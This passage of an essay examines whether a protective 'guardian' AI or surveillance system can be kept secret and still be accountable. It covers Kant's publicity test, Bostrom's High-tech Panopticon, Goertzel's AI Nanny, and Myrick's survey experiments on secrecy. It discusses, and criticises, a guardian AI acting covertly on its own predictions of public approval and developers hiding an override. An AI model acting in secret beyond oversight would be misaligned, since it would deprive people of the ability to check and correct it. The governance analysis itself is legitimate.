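The public cannot debate and approve hiding a particular guardian's existence, because the debate would reveal it. A legislature could pass a general law permitting secret guardians. Citizens would then suspect that one existed, but they could not discuss whether to keep it.

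The public could formally agree to keep the guardian's mandate and rules secret, but people would not know what they were agreeing to, so passing Thompson's test would mean little here. The test works best when citizens can picture the kind of thing they will not see. A guardian that acted worldwide would also affect billions of people who could not vote in the country that held the debate.

Mokrosinska's earlier article, *The People's Right to Know and State Secrecy* (2018), develops Thompson's idea that some of the best reasons for openness also support some secrecy. Citizens have a right to government information, but they disagree about what it covers, so a democratic legislature has to settle the matter. Its decision also determines what citizens may not see, which gives public rules about secrecy a democratic basis. The weakness is that the legislators and officials who decide what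 to withhold are the citizens' agents, and some of the hidden information may concern their own conduct.

Immanuel Kant proposed a stricter-sounding test, under which an action that affects other people's rights is wrong if its guiding principle could not be made public. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that the test applies only to the principle, so the action itself can stay hidden. The guardian's operators could announce, without naming anyone, that it watches people who buy parts for nuclear weapons. The test is also hypothetical. Officials ask themselves whether the principle *could* be public, and they may judge their own policies too leniently. The legal philosopher David Luban suggests that officials are more likely to make policies that could survive publicity if there is a real chance that those policies will become public.

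### Bostrom's watchers and Goertzel's nanny

Two well-known proposals for protecting humanity with surveillance treat openness differently. Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that continued technological progress will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless governments become much better at preventing crimes and at cooperating. He leaves open whether it is true. He thinks that if someone discovered an easy way to destroy cities, states might have to watch everybody all the time.

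To show what this could involve, Bostrom describes a "High-tech Panopticon". Everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones. AI software examines the recordings and passes suspicious ones to human officers, who can question the wearer or send the police. Other people and AI systems watch the officers to prevent abuse. He calculates that if the cost fell to about $140 per person a year, monitoring everyone would cost less than 1 percent of world economic output.

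The existence of such a system would be obvious, since everybody would be wearing part of it, but the reason for it might still be secret. Bostrom mentions the objection that a government which justifies drastic measures with secret information becomes "dangerously unaccountable to its citizens". He also accepts that building the system, even for use only in an emergency, creates a risk of "turnkey totalitarianism", in which a later ruler only has to switch it on.

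Bostrom suggests "structured transparency" as a safeguard. The system would work only if several independent parties gave permission, and each official would see only the information needed for a particular decision, with names and other details removed where possible. This would make abuse harder, but it mainly limits what the watchers can see, and the public would also need to know what they had done. Bostrom says he will discuss the downsides of surveillance very little, and he gives no overall verdict, so it would be unfair to read his paper as a finished plan.

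In *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?* (2011), the AI researcher Ben Goertzel proposed something closer to a guardian AI. His AI Nanny would be somewhat more intelligent than people, with access to worldwide surveillance and control of a large force of robots. It would block dangerous technologies while humanity worked out how to build much more powerful AI safely. It would have to hand over control to a more intelligent AI within 200 years, a number he calls somewhat arbitrary.

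The Nanny has a strong built-in inhibition against actions whose results a strong majority of people would oppose if they knew about the actions in advance. This rule resembles Kant's test and has the same weakness: the Nanny could act in secret whenever it predicted that people would approve, and nobody would find out if the prediction was wrong. If it published its decisions afterwards, people could compare its predictions with what they actually thought. A majority rule would also do little to protect an unpopular minority.

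Goertzel considers the worry that the developers might secretly make the Nanny obey only them. He answers that other people who suspected this would probably capture and torture the developers to get the password, so the developers would have good reason not to do it. This is a poor safeguard, since people might suspect honest developers too, and a developer with sole control of the Nanny would be very difficult to capture. His other answer, an open, international and democratic project, is better because more people with different loyalties could inspect the design, which would make a hidden override less likely. Yet he also thinks that one party might create the Nanny without asking anyone's permission, and he does not say how openness would be preserved in that case.

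### Whether citizens object to secrecy

If most people do not mind secrecy, a public debate about it may produce few limits. *Why So Secretive?* (Myrick, 2020) tested American attitudes in three survey experiments, each with 1,000 adults. Participants read about an imaginary foreign crisis, such as a dictator torturing his people, and an American intervention. In some versions the government had informed the public, and in others it had kept the operation completely secret. Participants rated their approval from 1 to 7, then learned whether the operation had succeeded and rated it again.

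| Experiment | Effect of secrecy on approval before the outcome | After the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Sending troops or sending money and weapons | −0.60 | −0.16 |
| 2. With or without strong public opposition | −0.57 | −0.29 |
| 3. Secrecy that gave no operational advantage | −0.89 | −0.55 |

Success raised approval by about 1.2 points, and across Myrick's analyses its effect was 2.5 to 6.5 times as large as secrecy's. She concludes that Americans have only a weak preference for openness and care much more about results. She found no evidence that they disliked secrecy more when the operation involved troops or when most of the public opposed it.

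The third experiment is the most relevant to a guardian. Participants objected more when experts had agreed that secrecy would not affect the outcome. This fits the idea that a guardian should hide only what it must, although they may have been reacting to what looked like deliberate deception.

The main result is harder to apply to a secret guardian, because Myrick told participants whether the operation had worked, and people living under such a guardian would seldom know. They might see only a long period without a catastrophe, which is weak evidence that the guardian prevented one. Its controllers could claim success and win the public's forgiveness without having prevented anything. The experiments also dealt with single operations abroad, and people might feel differently about a permanent system that watched them at home.

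### Greater capability and equal rivals

A more capable guardian would have less need to hide how it works. Goertzel compares his Nanny to a highly intelligent person supervising a room full of chimpanzees. The chimpanzees would gain little from reading the supervisor's rules. In the two-building example, the hidden draw reduces the loss from 1 to 2/3 when there is one guard. With two guards, both buildings are always safe, so secrecy has no further benefit. A guardian that could check every chemical order in the world would not need a secret threshold.

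Some reasons for secrecy would remain even if a protective superintelligence were very capable. An innocent suspect would still want privacy. Knowledge of an easily made weapon would still be dangerous unless the superintelligence could stop everyone who tried to use it, and it would become dangerous again if the superintelligence ever failed. But as the superintelligence became more capable, the protective case for hiding its methods and capabilities would weaken, while the people who controlled it would gain more from secrecy personally because exclusive access would be more valuable.

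This argument assumes that nobody else has a system of similar ability. Against an equal rival, secrecy about methods can matter for years, because the rival could understand those methods well enough to defeat them. If it obtained a copy of the guardian's model, it could run it to predict every decision that did not depend on hidden information or a truly random draw. Bostrom cites a former commander of the US Pacific Fleet, who recalled a period in the Cold War when American forces knew the identity and exact location of each Soviet submarine. If Soviet commanders had known this, they could have changed their patrols or looked for ways to make the submarines quieter.

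Equal rivals may also want to be unpredictable. A threat to start a nuclear war is hardly credible, because carrying it out would be disastrous for everyone, but a threat to do something that *might* lead to one is more believable. Bostrom suggests that the superpowers may have kept their plans somewhat ambiguous for this reason. The same ambiguity could make two guardians more likely to misread each other, so they also have a reason to share some information, such as what each would treat as an attack.

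A large lead might not last, either. Bostrom suggests that a country may be unable to keep its weapons secret once they are more than about a generation ahead of its enemy's. If so, a country that rushed to build ever stronger guardians would mainly help its rivals advance faster, and might soon face an equal.

Even a rival as powerful as the guardian would justify keeping only some information secret. The rival would gain a military advantage from the guardian's weights, its methods and the gaps in its abilities, but little from reading its mandate, its general rules or a ten-year-old decision with the names removed. The guardian's controllers would be tempted to cite the rival as a reason to hide all of this, and they would probably also assess how strong the rival was. Overseers would therefore need their own evidence that the rival existed and could use the information before accepting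 the claim.
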